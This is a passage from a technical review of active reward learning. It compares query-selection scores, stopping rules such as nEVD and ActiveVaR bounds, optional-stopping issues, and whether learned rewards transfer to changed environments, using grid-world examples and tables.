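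Each cell of the other grids had its own reward, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. On the 10 × 10 grid, the agent could start in only two cells. νPAC-EIG, the version that weights each state by how often the apprentice should visit it, reached zero regret by question 50. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR were well behind, and plain PAC-EIG did only about as well as those two, so νPAC-EIG's advantage came from the weighting.

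An apprentice with two starting cells and γ = 0.9 collects most of its value within about 20 steps, so it needs to know the right action only along a few routes. Reward-EIG counts information about a distant corner in full. ActiveVaR scores each state as if the apprentice started there, so it can also lead to queries about cells the apprentice never reaches.

The formula for νPAC-EIG doesn't fully explain its lead, because a state with a small weight can still score as highly as one with a large weight. Because of the random actions, the apprentice could occasionally reach almost any cell, so few weights should be exactly zero. The lead may depend on how the program estimated the weights. If it counted visits in a limited number of simulated runs, cells off the usual routes would get a weight of zero and drop out of the score. The proof that PAC-EIG can't get stuck covers only the plain version,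 not νPAC-EIG.

On the 8 × 8 grid, where the agent could start anywhere, Reward-EIG, PAC-EIG and ActiveVaR ended with similar regret and had learned similar amounts about the reward. Bajgar and colleagues infer that learning the reward and learning the policy go together in this setting. That is plausible, because the apprentice has to know what to do in every cell.

But Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG may have tied because, with only about 250 reward samples on a grid of this size, PAC-EIG's groups were too small for its scores to differ from Reward-EIG's. ActiveVaR doesn't use this calculation, so its tie with the other two is better evidence.

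The experiment also provides little evidence about the size of mistakes. PAC-EIG counted any immediate regret of 0.01 or more as large, and 0.01 is tiny compared with the spread of the rewards. Almost every wrong action therefore fell into the same category, so PAC-EIG mostly measured uncertainty about which actions were better.

The two entropy scores did worse even on this grid. Lopes's policy entropy left more regret than the three leading methods, and averaged-policy entropy brought little improvement after about 50 questions. Some actions are inherently tied on grids of this kind. In a corner, staying put and walking into either wall have the same effect, so if staying is best, the expert will always choose evenly among the three.

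### One grid, four discount factors

Cohn and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they kept the grid the same and changed only the discount factor. They compared expected myopic gain (EMG) with Lopes's policy entropy over five questions. The grid had 21 × 21 cells and two sources of reward, each of which could be a goal or a puddle to avoid. The learner always started in the same place and asked an expert who always named the best action.

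Crossing the grid from corner to corner takes 40 steps. The table's second column shows how much of a steady reward's value falls within those 40 steps.

| Discount factor | Value in the first 40 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | EMG ahead throughout, policy entropy about as good as random |
| 0.9 | 99% | EMG ahead after questions 2 to 4 |
| 0.99 | 33% | Smaller gap, policy entropy ahead after questions 4 and 5 |
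| 0.999 | 4% | EMG ahead again |

At a discount factor of 0.2, the first two steps account for 96% of the value, so only decisions near the start matter, but policy entropy led the learner to ask about uncertain decisions anywhere on the grid. Average losses were very small, though, at less than 0.0007.

Cohn and colleagues expected EMG's advantage to disappear as the discount factor approached 1, and were surprised when it came back at 0.999. At 0.99, both the route and the destination mattered, and policy entropy caught up. At 0.999, the penalty for walking through a puddle was negligible compared with the reward from staying near a goal for a very long time, so EMG favoured questions about the area around the goal, while policy entropy did not. The advantage therefore depends on how concentrated the value is, which isn't always the same as how many states the policy visits.

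EMG is by definition the best possible score for a single question, so its lead after the first question was guaranteed. Cohn and colleagues also measured the loss from the starting state, which favours EMG because EMG takes that state into account and policy entropy ignores it. νPAC-EIG had a similar advantage on the 10 × 10 grid. Neither experiment tested policy entropy weighted by expected visits, which would have been a useful control, so some of the apparent benefit of measuring value may come from knowing where the policy will start.

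### Robots in a corridor

Lindner and colleagues tested learning the reward against learning the policy in continuous environments, using ratings and comparisons instead of demonstrations. In one task, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner could ask for ratings of short clips from anywhere in the corridor. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings for two robots.

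| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies computed once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the reward worked no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions over the whole corridor. IDRL, which chooses questions to learn about the difference in return between two candidate policies, started with clips near the robot's starting position and moved on to other parts of the corridor as the learned policy began to move the robot. It found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall.

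IDRL also outperformed the other methods on 10 × 10 grids where the agent had to find the most valuable object. One of these was an older method that chooses the question expected to change the current policy most. It does not account for the policy's value, and a large change in a policy can be a small improvement.

In a driving task, however, IDRL was only slightly better than information gain about the reward. The learner could only ask the expert to compare pairs of policies, each optimal for some plausible reward, which may explain the small difference. With these questions, even a method that ignores the policy can't ask much about irrelevant behaviour. In the corridor, by contrast, the clips came from a noisy exploration policy that went everywhere.

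On eight standard simulated control tasks, such as walking, IDRL was ahead on average after 1,400 comparisons, but it did worse than random questions on a few, including making a two-legged "cheetah" run. Each task had only five runs. IDRL's candidate policies also supplied extra clips for the expert to compare, which helped in some tasks and hurt in others, so the averages don't isolate the effect of the score.

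### How much a random question teaches

The share of the state space that matters can't explain every result. On 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, Brown and colleagues found that ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than Lopes's policy entropy or random questions. But when the user critiqued whole trajectories instead of naming single actions, ActiveVaR was only a little better than random.

Brown and colleagues think this happened because every cell had a value for every feature, so a trajectory from almost anywhere revealed something about many of the weights. They then built a grid with sparse features, where only a few starting states led to informative trajectories, and ActiveVaR's advantage became much larger. On a similar grid with barriers, random selection needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

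The gap on the grid with barriers arose because informative questions were rare. It can't be explained by the policy using only part of the grid, because every state was a possible starting state. The rarity of informative questions is a separate reason to choose questions carefully, and it should favour any method that can recognise an informative one. The figure of 3.45 also comes from a layout designed to make random choice look bad, and is based on the kind of loss that ActiveVaR aims to reduce.

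Choosing questions by policy uncertainty can also beat choosing them at random when every state matters. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) modelled an expert as pursuing a series of subgoal states. They tested active learning on random decision processes with 100 states and 10 actions, and measured the loss over all states. Their learner predicted the expert's next action and asked about the states where its prediction was least certain. They measured uncertainty by the prediction's entropy, by the probability of the most likely action, and by the gap in probability between the two most likely actions. All three measures clearly beat random questions over 200 runs.

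Šošić and colleagues didn't test a score based on reward or value, so we can't use their results to rank the views. All three scores would also fail in the jail, where five equally likely actions give the highest entropy, the lowest top probability and no gap. The tests used random transitions, which make exact ties between actions unlikely, and this may be why the problem didn't appear.

### Questions against computing time

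One experiment favours choosing questions by information gain about the reward over choosing them by a measure of regret. When the user critiqued trajectories, Cui and Niekum's information-gain method reached a lower loss than the regret-based ActiveVaR with the same number of questions. But it was far slower, taking 866 seconds against 0.01. Brown and colleagues, who reported these timings, put the difference at three orders of magnitude, although it is nearly five.

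The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the measure. Cui and Niekum's method picks a whole trajectory based on how informative it is, whereas ActiveVaR picks only a starting state and then shows what the current policy would do from there. Some of the benefit may come from showing the user more varied behaviour.

Information gain isn't always slow either, since Bajgar and colleagues avoid the slowness by reusing one set of reward samples. Brown and colleagues probably leave the time needed to draw reward samples out of their timings, since they report only 0.0015 seconds for a random question.

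EMG is also slow, but it can do well with few candidate questions. In a driving task with infinitely many states, Cohn and colleagues let each method choose from a random set of questions. EMG did better with 16 candidates than policy entropy did with 1,024, but it needed roughly three times as much computation because it takes about 200 times as long per candidate. When computing time was limited, their hybrid of EMG and policy entropy outperformed both methods.

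### Experts who follow the formula

Simulated experts gave the answers in nearly all of these experiments. In Bajgar and colleagues' tests, the expert used the same Boltzmann formula and the same β as the learner. Even for their table-setting task, Brown and colleagues simulated the demonstrations and tested only the final rewards on the real robot. They found that ActiveVaR led to smaller placement errors than random questions over 100 trials, but didn't compare it with another measure on this task.

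The researchers collected human demonstrations for a driving simulator by steering the car themselves. As they added demonstrations, the questions moved towards rarer situations. The task had no known reward, so they couldn't measure whether the questions led to a better policy.

The ranking of the methods could change if the expert doesn't act as the formula assumes. Suppose the better action leads by 1 in each of two decisions, but a driver takes more care over the first. The driver acts with β = 2 in the first decision and β = 0.5 in the second, while the learner assumes β = 1 for both. After many answers, the learner will estimate leads of 2 and 0.5. It will identify the better action in each decision but estimate that the first matters four times as much as the second. A score based only on the best actions would be unaffected in the long run, whereas EMG and ActiveVaR would put too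 much weight on the first decision.

None of these comparisons tests such a case. Šošić and colleagues come closest, because their expert picked the best action 90% of the time regardless of the stakes, while their learner assumed the expert would make fewer mistakes when more was at stake. But they tested only policy uncertainty, so their result doesn't show which measure works best under such a mismatch.

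### A theorem about exploration

A theorem in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, October 2026) seems to bear directly on the dispute. Kandemir and Çelikok study an agent that must learn how its environment works by acting in it, while its reward function stays the same. The agent explores by adding a bonus to actions that should teach it more. The bonus must be large enough to cover the error in the agent's value estimates, or the agent may abandon a good action after a few unlucky results.

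After $N$ tries of an action, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the information from another try shrinks as $1/N$. Between the 100th and the 10,000th try, the error falls by a factor of 10 and the information by a factor of 100. A bonus equal to a fixed multiple of the information therefore becomes too small relative to the error. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a four-state environment where an agent using this bonus has at least a 1 in 24 chance of trying the best action only a limited number of times, however long it runs. Its expected total regret then grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

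Using the square root of the information gain, suitably scaled, corrects the rate, so with an accurate description of the states, total regret grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps. But this guarantee is no better than that of a method that estimates the error in value directly. Information gain has an advantage over that method only if the reward can change in response to the data the agent has collected. The error estimate is reliable for a reward chosen in advance, but an adversary who has seen the data can choose a reward for which the estimate is wrong.

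The theorem applies to reward learning only by analogy. Kandemir and Çelikok's agent doesn't know the dynamics and loses reward while it explores. An active reward learner usually knows the dynamics and asks its questions before it acts, so a poor question wastes the expert's time but earns no bad rewards. It also ranks questions by score instead of adding information to reward. Taking the square root of every score wouldn't change the ranking, so the failure in the theorem can't occur. The contrast between a fixed goal and a changing one still applies. A learner with one fixed task can ignore whatever doesn't affect that task, but if the task may change, some of what it ignored may matter later.

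## Disputed point: when the learner may stop asking

Choosing good questions saves the expert's time only if the learner also stops once its policy is good enough. Every stopping rule compares some number with a threshold, and the rules differ in what that number means to the person setting the threshold.

| What the learner checks | What the threshold means | It may never stop if | It may stop too early if |
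|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the reward parameters | Spread, in squared reward units | A direction is unidentified | Small reward errors add up over a long task |
| Policy entropy | Unpredictable or disputed actions, in bits | Actions are tied | An unlikely mistake would be very costly |
| Information gain of the best question | Bits per question | The threshold is zero | The expert is noisy, so each answer reveals little |
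| Changes in the policy | Demonstrations in a row without a change | The best guess keeps shifting | The demonstrations repeat each other |
| Agreement with held-out demonstrations | Matches with the expert's actions | A held-out action is a mistake or a tie | Few demonstrations are held out |
| Bound on loss | Value lost, at a stated probability | The questions can't reveal the remaining risk | The prior or the model of the expert is wrong |

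Brown and colleagues object that Lopes's policy entropy has no meaningful stopping level. If a learner is 99% sure which of two actions is better, the entropy of that choice is 0.08 bits, whether a mistake would reduce the reward by 0.01 or 1,000. A user who sets the threshold at 0.1 bits would let the learner stop asking in either case, without knowing how much reward is at risk.

### Stopping when no question is worth its cost

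Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, ask people to compare robot trajectories and give each question $Q$ a cost $c(Q)$, such as the time it takes to answer. The robot stops when even the best question costs more than it is worth:

$$\max_Q\,\big[\,I(w;\,q \mid Q, D) - c(Q)\,\big] < 0$$

Here $w$ stands for the reward weights and $q$ for the answer. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is exactly the right moment to stop. Answers can reveal some of the same information, so a list of questions never yields more than the sum of what each would yield alone. If no single question yields enough information to justify asking it, no list of questions does either.

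The proof covers only lists of questions fixed in advance. If a robot can choose its second question after hearing the first answer, the rule can make it stop too early, even by the rule's own standard. Suppose there are three possible rewards, with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Question A shows whether the first is true. Question B separates the second from the third, but gets a random answer if the first is true. Asked first, A gives 0.47 bits of information on average and B gives 0.1, so if each question carries a penalty of 0.48 bits, the rule has the robot ask neither. But asking A, and then B only if A rules out the first reward, would gain 0.57 bits on average for an average penalty of 0.53.

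A bigger difficulty is choosing the cost. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users with known rewards and chose a cost that would make the robot stop roughly when its learned weights stopped getting closer to the true ones. With 100 new simulated users, the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same result, again in four simulated environments, for robots that learn from both demonstrations and comparisons. Neither result shows how well the robot behaves after it stops.

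With a noisy expert, the two can differ. In the earlier example with two decisions, an answer about the unsettled decision was worth only 0.044 bits. If the learner asked only when an answer was worth at least 0.05 bits, it would never ask about that decision and would keep an even chance of getting it wrong.

Measuring the gain in value instead of bits doesn't remove the problem, because expected myopic gain was still zero in the example where no single answer could change the policy but three could. Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, found a similar problem in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probabilistic model to search for the best input to an expensive function. One rule in the comparison stopped when the expected improvement from the next trial was small. To make it succeed 95% of the time, Wilson had to set its cutoff at the user's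 tolerance divided by 32,768.

Information gain can guarantee a small loss if the information is about the loss. The first theorem of Bajgar and colleagues gives a minimum gain that at least one question must offer as long as no policy meets the PAC condition. Their proof uses only the fact that the apprentice policy fails this condition. So if every question offers less than the minimum, the apprentice policy itself must meet the condition.

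However, waiting for the information gain to fall below the theorem's minimum wastes questions. In the earlier delivery robot example with two candidate rewards, a learner that checks the posterior loss directly could stop after about six questions, once one place led by three answers. Waiting for the information gain to fall far enough requires a lead of 11 answers, which takes about 26 questions. Checking the posterior loss directly also works on larger problems. On Bajgar and colleagues' 10 × 10 grid with two starting cells, νPAC-EIG met the PAC condition with ε = δ = 0.1 by question 50.

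### Unchanged policies and held-out demonstrations

Trinh and colleagues adapted two simpler rules from supervised learning. Under the convergence rule, the learner stops when its policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations. Under the held-out rule, it sets aside some demonstrations, such as every fifth one, and stops when its policy matches the expert's action in all of those.

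A policy can stay the same because it is right or because the expert keeps giving similar demonstrations. With the convergence rule set to three, three demonstrations of the same action in the same state may be enough to stop the learner.

The held-out rule tests the policy on new cases, but the first test is weak. If the learner holds out every fifth demonstration, it has only one to test against after the first five. A policy that is wrong in 20% of states has an 80% chance of passing. Later, the test can become too strict. If the expert errs 10% of the time, a perfect policy has only a 12% chance of matching 20 held-out actions. The rule also counts all mismatches equally, so one held-out action that is tied with the policy's choice can keep the learner asking indefinitely.

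### Turning a loss into a percentage

A bound on loss has the most useful threshold, because loss is what the user cares about. But ActiveVaR lets the learner stop only when the α-VaR is low in every state, which may never happen. At the fork described earlier, for example, the α-VaR stays at 9 forever.

The user also has to choose the threshold, which is hard in units of reward. In an appendix, Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the loss by the optimal value, so that 5% would mean a return within 5% of the best possible. Trinh and colleagues' nEVD uses the gap to a random policy instead:

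$$\mathrm{nEVD}(\pi, R) = \frac{V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R}{V^*_R - V^{\mathrm{rand}}_R}$$

An nEVD of 0 means that the policy is optimal, and 1 means that it is no better than acting at random. For users who already have a working policy, Trinh and colleagues also define the percent improvement over a baseline:

$$\mathrm{PIOB}(\pi, R) = \frac{V^{\pi}_R - V^{\mathrm{base}}_R}{V^{\mathrm{base}}_R}$$

These measures behave differently in the delivery robot example. Suppose the robot starts in the yard, crosses to the dock with probability one half at each step, and stays there once it arrives. The table uses the random policy as the baseline.

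| Reward | Best value | Apprentice's value | Random policy's value | Loss ÷ best value | nEVD | PIOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 8.18 | 4.5 | 9% | 18% | 82% |
| Double | 18 | 16.36 | 9 | 9% | 18% | 82% |
| Add 5 | 59 | 58.18 | 54.5 | 1.4% | 18% | 7% |
| Subtract 1 | −1 | −1.82 | −5.5 | −82% | 18% | −67% |
| Potential shaping, 8 in the yard | 1 | 0.18 | −3.5 | 82% | 18% | −105% |

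All five rewards rank policies in the same order, and nEVD is the only measure that is the same for all of them. It is a ratio of two value differences. Offsets and shaping cancel in each difference, and the scale cancels in the ratio. Dividing a policy's value difference by the best value instead removes only the scale. If the best value is negative, the result is never above zero, so every policy passes the stopping test, however bad it is.

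PIOB has the same flaw. Subtracting 1 from the reward gives a robot that stays in the yard forever a value of −10 and an apparent improvement of 82%, while the much better apprentice in the table gets −67%. Negative values are common in tasks with a small penalty for each step, such as Trinh and colleagues' introductory grid. Dividing the improvement by the gap between the best policy and the baseline would solve this. With a random baseline, the result is 1 minus the nEVD, or 82% in every row.

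But nEVD is a poor stopping criterion when a random policy is almost as good as the best one. In a single choice between two actions, a random policy loses on average half the difference in reward between them, and the wrong action loses all of it. The wrong action therefore has an nEVD of 200%, whether the difference is 10 or 0.001. If the actions are tied, the formula divides zero by zero. With β = 1 and a true difference of 0.01, a learner needs roughly 100,000 answers to be 95% sure which action is better, although the wrong one would lose only 0.01 each time.

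A very bad random policy causes the opposite problem, because it can make a poor policy look acceptable. Suppose three actions give rewards of 10, 0 and −290. The random policy averages −93.3, which is 103.3 below the best policy. Taking the second action loses the whole reward of 10, but its nEVD is only 9.7%, which meets a 10% threshold. Without the third action, which no sensible policy would take, its nEVD would be 200%.

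Normalisation is unnecessary if the task has a natural unit, such as distance in Brown and colleagues' table-setting experiments. They tested the bound on placing the vase and on putting a spoon in a bowl among six distracting objects. After each demonstration, they compared the 0.95-VaR with the largest actual placement error over 200 random layouts. Averaged over 100 trials, the bound stayed above the error and became tighter with more demonstrations. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the bound held 95% of the time, because the average bound can stay above the average error even if the bound fails in some trials.

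### The rules compared in simulation and with people

Trinh and colleagues tested their nEVD rule against the convergence and held-out rules in four environments. Two had discrete states, a grid and a looping road with traffic. The other two were continuous, a moon landing and a task in which a robot had to move smoothly around a pit of lava. The simulated expert always acted optimally. The learner stopped when the 0.95-VaR of its nEVD fell below a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.5.

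They scored accuracy by

$$F_1 = \frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac12(FP + FN)}$$

A true positive (TP) is a stop when the true loss is within the threshold. A false positive (FP) is a stop when the true loss exceeds the threshold, and a false negative (FN) is a failure to stop when the policy is already good enough. A perfect rule scores 1.

In the discrete environments, the nEVD rule had an F1 score near 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. Overall, the two rules' F1 scores did not differ significantly. The convergence rule was significantly less accurate. It needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the nEVD rule in the discrete environments (a median difference of 12%), but more in the continuous ones, where the most probable reward kept changing.

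F1 counts a premature stop and an unnecessary question as equally bad. For a robot that lifts patients, a premature stop is much worse, so the false positive rate matters more than F1. In the test with noisy demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, but the false positive rate stayed below 5% only until about 20% were.

PIOB also did well. In the discrete environments, its F1 score was 1.00 when the required improvement was 20% and 0.95 when it was 60%. In the continuous environments, it scored 0.99 throughout. These scores don't show what happens when someone adds a constant to the reward.

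Choosing questions by ActiveVaR's score reduced the share of states the learner needed by 13% in the discrete environments, under both nEVD and PIOB, without making the stopping decision less accurate. Trinh and colleagues calculate that a stopping rule based on Abbeel and Ng's bound would need about 1.6 million demonstrations to reach a threshold of 0.1.

Eleven people then taught the learner on the grid and the road, without knowing which stopping rule was in use. The nEVD threshold was 0.3.

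| Measure | nEVD | Convergence | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Road: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Grid: user rating, out of 5 | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Road: user rating, out of 5 | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People made mistakes in 14% of their demonstrations on the grid and 8% on the road. Both rates are within the range where the rule still worked in simulation.

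The learner also stopped after seeing over 60% fewer demonstrations than in simulation at the same threshold. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people picked more informative examples than a random choice of states would provide. That is plausible, but human errors could also have made the learner overconfident. Ratings can't settle this, because a user may not notice a serious mistake in a rarely visited state.

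### Checking until the bound passes

ActiveVaR and the algorithm from Trinh and colleagues both check the bound after every demonstration and stop the first time it passes. In ordinary statistics, this practice is well known to produce too many false findings. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes 10,000 simulations with no true difference, in which the experimenter checked a standard 95% interval after every batch of data and stopped if the whole interval lay above zero. This gave a false finding in 16.4% of runs, compared with the 2.5% expected from a single planned check.

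Repeated checking doesn't affect posterior probabilities in the same way, because the decision to stop depends only on the data, and the posterior already takes all the data into account. If the true reward comes from the learner's prior and the expert follows the assumed model, at least 95% of the runs that stop at a correctly computed 95% bound will have a loss within the threshold, however often the learner checks.

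That 95% is an average over all the rewards the prior allows and need not hold for any particular one. Suppose a learner in the two-action example stops as soon as it is 95% sure which action is better. If the true lead is only 0.001, chance largely decides which action is ahead when the learner stops, so it picks the wrong one in nearly half of all runs. The prior gives leads this small a probability of less than one in a thousand, so these failures barely affect the average. With a threshold in units of reward, they would also be harmless, since the loss is at most 0.001, but under nEVD each one is a loss of 200%.

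The average is reassuring only if the prior is realistic. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) simulates a researcher who collects data until the posterior odds reach 10 to 1 or the sample reaches 25. The odds were accurate when the true effects came from the prior. When the true effect was fixed at one plausible value, the odds were slightly off for a sample size chosen in advance, but much too high when the researcher stopped early. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) also cautions that accuracy averaged over a prior has little practical meaning if the prior is only a convenient default. ActiveVaR and the nEVD rule both use such a default, a uniform prior over reward weights.

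Repeated checking causes a separate problem with sampling error. If each check has a 5% chance of producing a bound that is too low, the chance of at least one such bound can reach 64% over 20 checks with independent samples. Trinh and colleagues' algorithm uses the same rank at every check, so it doesn't allow for this.

Wilson's method divides the permitted failure probability δ into one part for uncertainty about the function and another for sampling error, then spreads the second part over all the planned checks. A reward learner could do the same, and its test would be only slightly stricter. With 1,000 independent samples and 20 planned checks, it would use the 969th smallest loss instead of the 962nd.

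Wilson's tests also show how much the guarantee depends on the model. When the algorithm knew the distribution that the functions came from, it found a good enough solution in 96% to 100% of runs, against a target of 95%. When it had to estimate properties such as smoothness from the data, success fell to 88% and 92% on two sets of random functions. On a standard test function called Hartmann-6, success fell to 64%, because in a third of all runs the algorithm estimated the function to be smoother than it was and settled on the wrong minimum. Overestimating β can mislead a reward learner in much the same way. Wilson recommends cautious priors and a generous fixed limit on the number of trials in case the rule never triggers.

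A worst-case rule needs no prior. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) have the learner ask whether the reward for an action is at least some number $b$. Each answer narrows the range of possible rewards. The learner then minimises its worst-case regret, much as in Lazzati and Metelli's method, and can stop when that regret is low enough. Suppose action 1 has a reward between 0.4 and 0.9 and action 2 has a reward between 0 and 0.5. Choosing action 1 loses at most 0.1, so the learner can stop asking if the user tolerates a loss of 0.1, even though both rewards are still uncertain by 0.5. The learner can safely check whether to stop after every answer if the answers are error-free, because they then never exclude the true reward.

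When answers are noisy, the learner needs a set of rewards that is unlikely ever to exclude the true one. The review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes "anytime-valid" methods, whose error limits hold however often someone looks at the data. These methods measure evidence against a hypothesis by a gambler's winnings in a game that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. *Unified Precision-Guaranteed Stopping Rules for Contextual Learning* (2026) proves such an error limit for a learner that must find a nearly optimal action in each of several contexts.

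The same idea would work for a Boltzmann expert with known β. The learner keeps every reward whose posterior probability is at least a tenth of its prior probability, and stops when its policy's loss is within the threshold for all of them. For the true reward, the prior probability divided by the posterior probability behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game. The gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever having more than 10, so the learner has at most a 10% chance of ever discarding the true reward, whichever reward that is. In the delivery robot example, one place would need a lead of four answers instead of three, which takes about nine questions instead of six.

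## Disputed point: whether certainty holds in a new environment

A regret of zero means that the learner knows what to do in one environment. Bajgar and colleagues, for example, define regret for known transition probabilities and a known distribution of starting states. But people often learn a reward, instead of copying a policy, so that they can reuse it when the environment changes. The main objection to policy-based measures is that they can reach zero even when the learner does not know what to do after such a change.

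νPAC-EIG's low regret on the grid with two starting cells does not guarantee low regret for a robot that starts in a far corner. Plain PAC-EIG aims for low immediate regret in every state, which, as Bajgar and colleagues point out, makes a policy reliable wherever it starts. A change in the dynamics (the transition probabilities) is harder to deal with than a new starting state because it changes the Q-values.

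### A path that was always open

Suppose a robot at a junction can take path A, B or C, and the task ends when it arrives. The learner has two equally likely reward samples.

| Reward sample | A | B | C | Best path | Best path with A blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | A | B |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | A | C |

With all paths open, A is best under both samples. The policy entropy over best actions and the regret under each sample are both zero, so a learner using either measure would stop asking. If a fallen tree then blocks A, the learner has an even chance of choosing the wrong path and losing 5, so its expected regret is 2.5 and its 0.95-VaR is 5.

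Demonstrations with all the paths open contain only a little of the missing information. At β = 1, the expert takes B or C only about once in 148 demonstrations, so one demonstration gives 0.006 bits about which of the two is better, compared with 0.94 bits if A is blocked. A learner using Reward-EIG would keep requesting demonstrations for these small gains, while one using a measure of regret would not.

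In this example, an irrelevant direction becomes relevant. The same can happen to an unidentified direction, and then no number of demonstrations in the training environment will help. A Boltzmann expert behaves identically under the delivery robot's original reward and the shaped version, which gives 9 for crossing from the yard to the dock and −9 for crossing back. Suppose a flood makes crossing from the yard succeed only one time in ten, while crossing back still always works. If the shaped reward gives the 9 for each attempt, even a failed one, the best policy under it is to leave the dock as soon as the robot arrives, because each failed attempt to return adds another 9. A robot that starts at the dock and follows this policy collects 1.7 under the original reward instead of 10.

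The problem disappears if the reward of 9 depends on arriving, because potential shaping of that kind is harmless under any dynamics. But a learner that assigns rewards to state–action pairs can't tell in training whether it does. Reward-EIG would stop too, because no demonstration in the training environment gives any information about this. Variance is a bad stopping criterion because some of it is permanent, but here that permanent variance would be a useful warning, although it also includes constant offsets, which remain harmless however the roads change.

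### Rewards that agree in every task

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that works for the same person on many tasks. The person's reward, θ, stays the same, and each task adds a known reward $R$. For a self-driving car, θ could cover courtesy to other drivers, while $R$ rewards parking in a particular space. The person always acts optimally for θ + $R$.

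Two rewards count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment and with every task reward. Only rewards that differ by a constant meet this condition. Suppose θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, and set the task reward to −θ′. Every policy is then optimal under θ′, because the total reward is zero everywhere. Under θ, at least two states still have different total rewards, so there is an environment where moving from the worse state to the better one is the only optimal choice. Doubling θ can also change which policies are optimal, because it changes how much courtesy matters compared with parking.

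If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. It builds an environment where the expert can either stay in a state forever or move to a reference state whose reward is zero. It sets the task reward in each state to minus its current guess, so the expert's choice shows whether the true reward is above or below the guess. One task tests every state at once, so if rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find each one to within 0.01. The method requires an expert who never errs and reveals a complete policy each time.

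In the other protocol, nature chooses the tasks, possibly as an adversary. The learner proposes a policy, and the person shows the optimal behaviour only if the policy loses more than ε. Amin and colleagues keep an ellipsoid of possible rewards and act on the reward at its centre. Each mistake rules out half the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest new ellipsoid around what remains. With $d$ unknown reward parameters, the number of mistakes is at most

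$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

They also prove that an adversary can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With $d = 10$ parameters and a tolerated loss of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per step, the upper bound is about 1,065 mistakes.

The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them. If nature repeats one task forever, the learner can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, without identifying θ. The policy view is right about that case. But if an unfamiliar task arrives after a thousand easy ones, the learner may fail at it. Such a failure may be acceptable if a car parks badly and gets corrected, but not if a robot is lifting a patient.

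### Measuring error in the target environment

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, measure the learner's error by its effect in a known target environment. Their learner can sample any state and action in a different source environment, whose dynamics it doesn't know, and see what the expert would do there. From these samples it estimates the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. The estimate is good enough if each reward $r$ in the true set has a counterpart $\hat r$ in the estimated set with

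$$\max_{s,a}\big|Q^*_{r}(s,a) - Q^*_{\hat r}(s,a)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

and each estimated reward has such a counterpart in the true set. Both Q-values are for the target environment. The first condition keeps the learner from missing the true reward, and the second keeps it from passing the test by including every possible reward. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds a general framework on the Hausdorff distance, which compares two sets in the same two-way fashion.

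An error in the reward matters only in states that good policies for the target environment visit, so the TRAVEL algorithm concentrates its samples on errors that could matter in those states. On a six-state chain, it found a nearly optimal policy with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed.

Metelli and colleagues assume that every reward that explains the expert in the source environment also explains the expert in the target. This assumption fails at the junction. Both sampled rewards explain why the expert takes A, but when A is blocked, only one explains why the expert takes B. The theory therefore covers errors from limited data, but not the ambiguity between these two rewards. Metelli and colleagues consider the assumption unavoidable in their setting, since an optimal expert's choice doesn't reveal how bad the other actions are. To do without it, they suggest either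 observing the expert in several environments or using an expert whose errors depend on the Q-values.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in this regularized setting, demonstrations under two sufficiently different dynamics are enough for a recovered reward to transfer to any dynamics. Demonstrations under one set of dynamics guarantee transfer only to small changes in those dynamics.

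*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) drops the assumption that the learner can sample any state directly. Its learner, AceIRL, must reach a state before it can observe the dynamics and the expert's action there. AceIRL plans in its own estimate of the environment and then acts in the real one, so although there is no separate target environment, an error in the estimate has much the same effect as a change in the dynamics.

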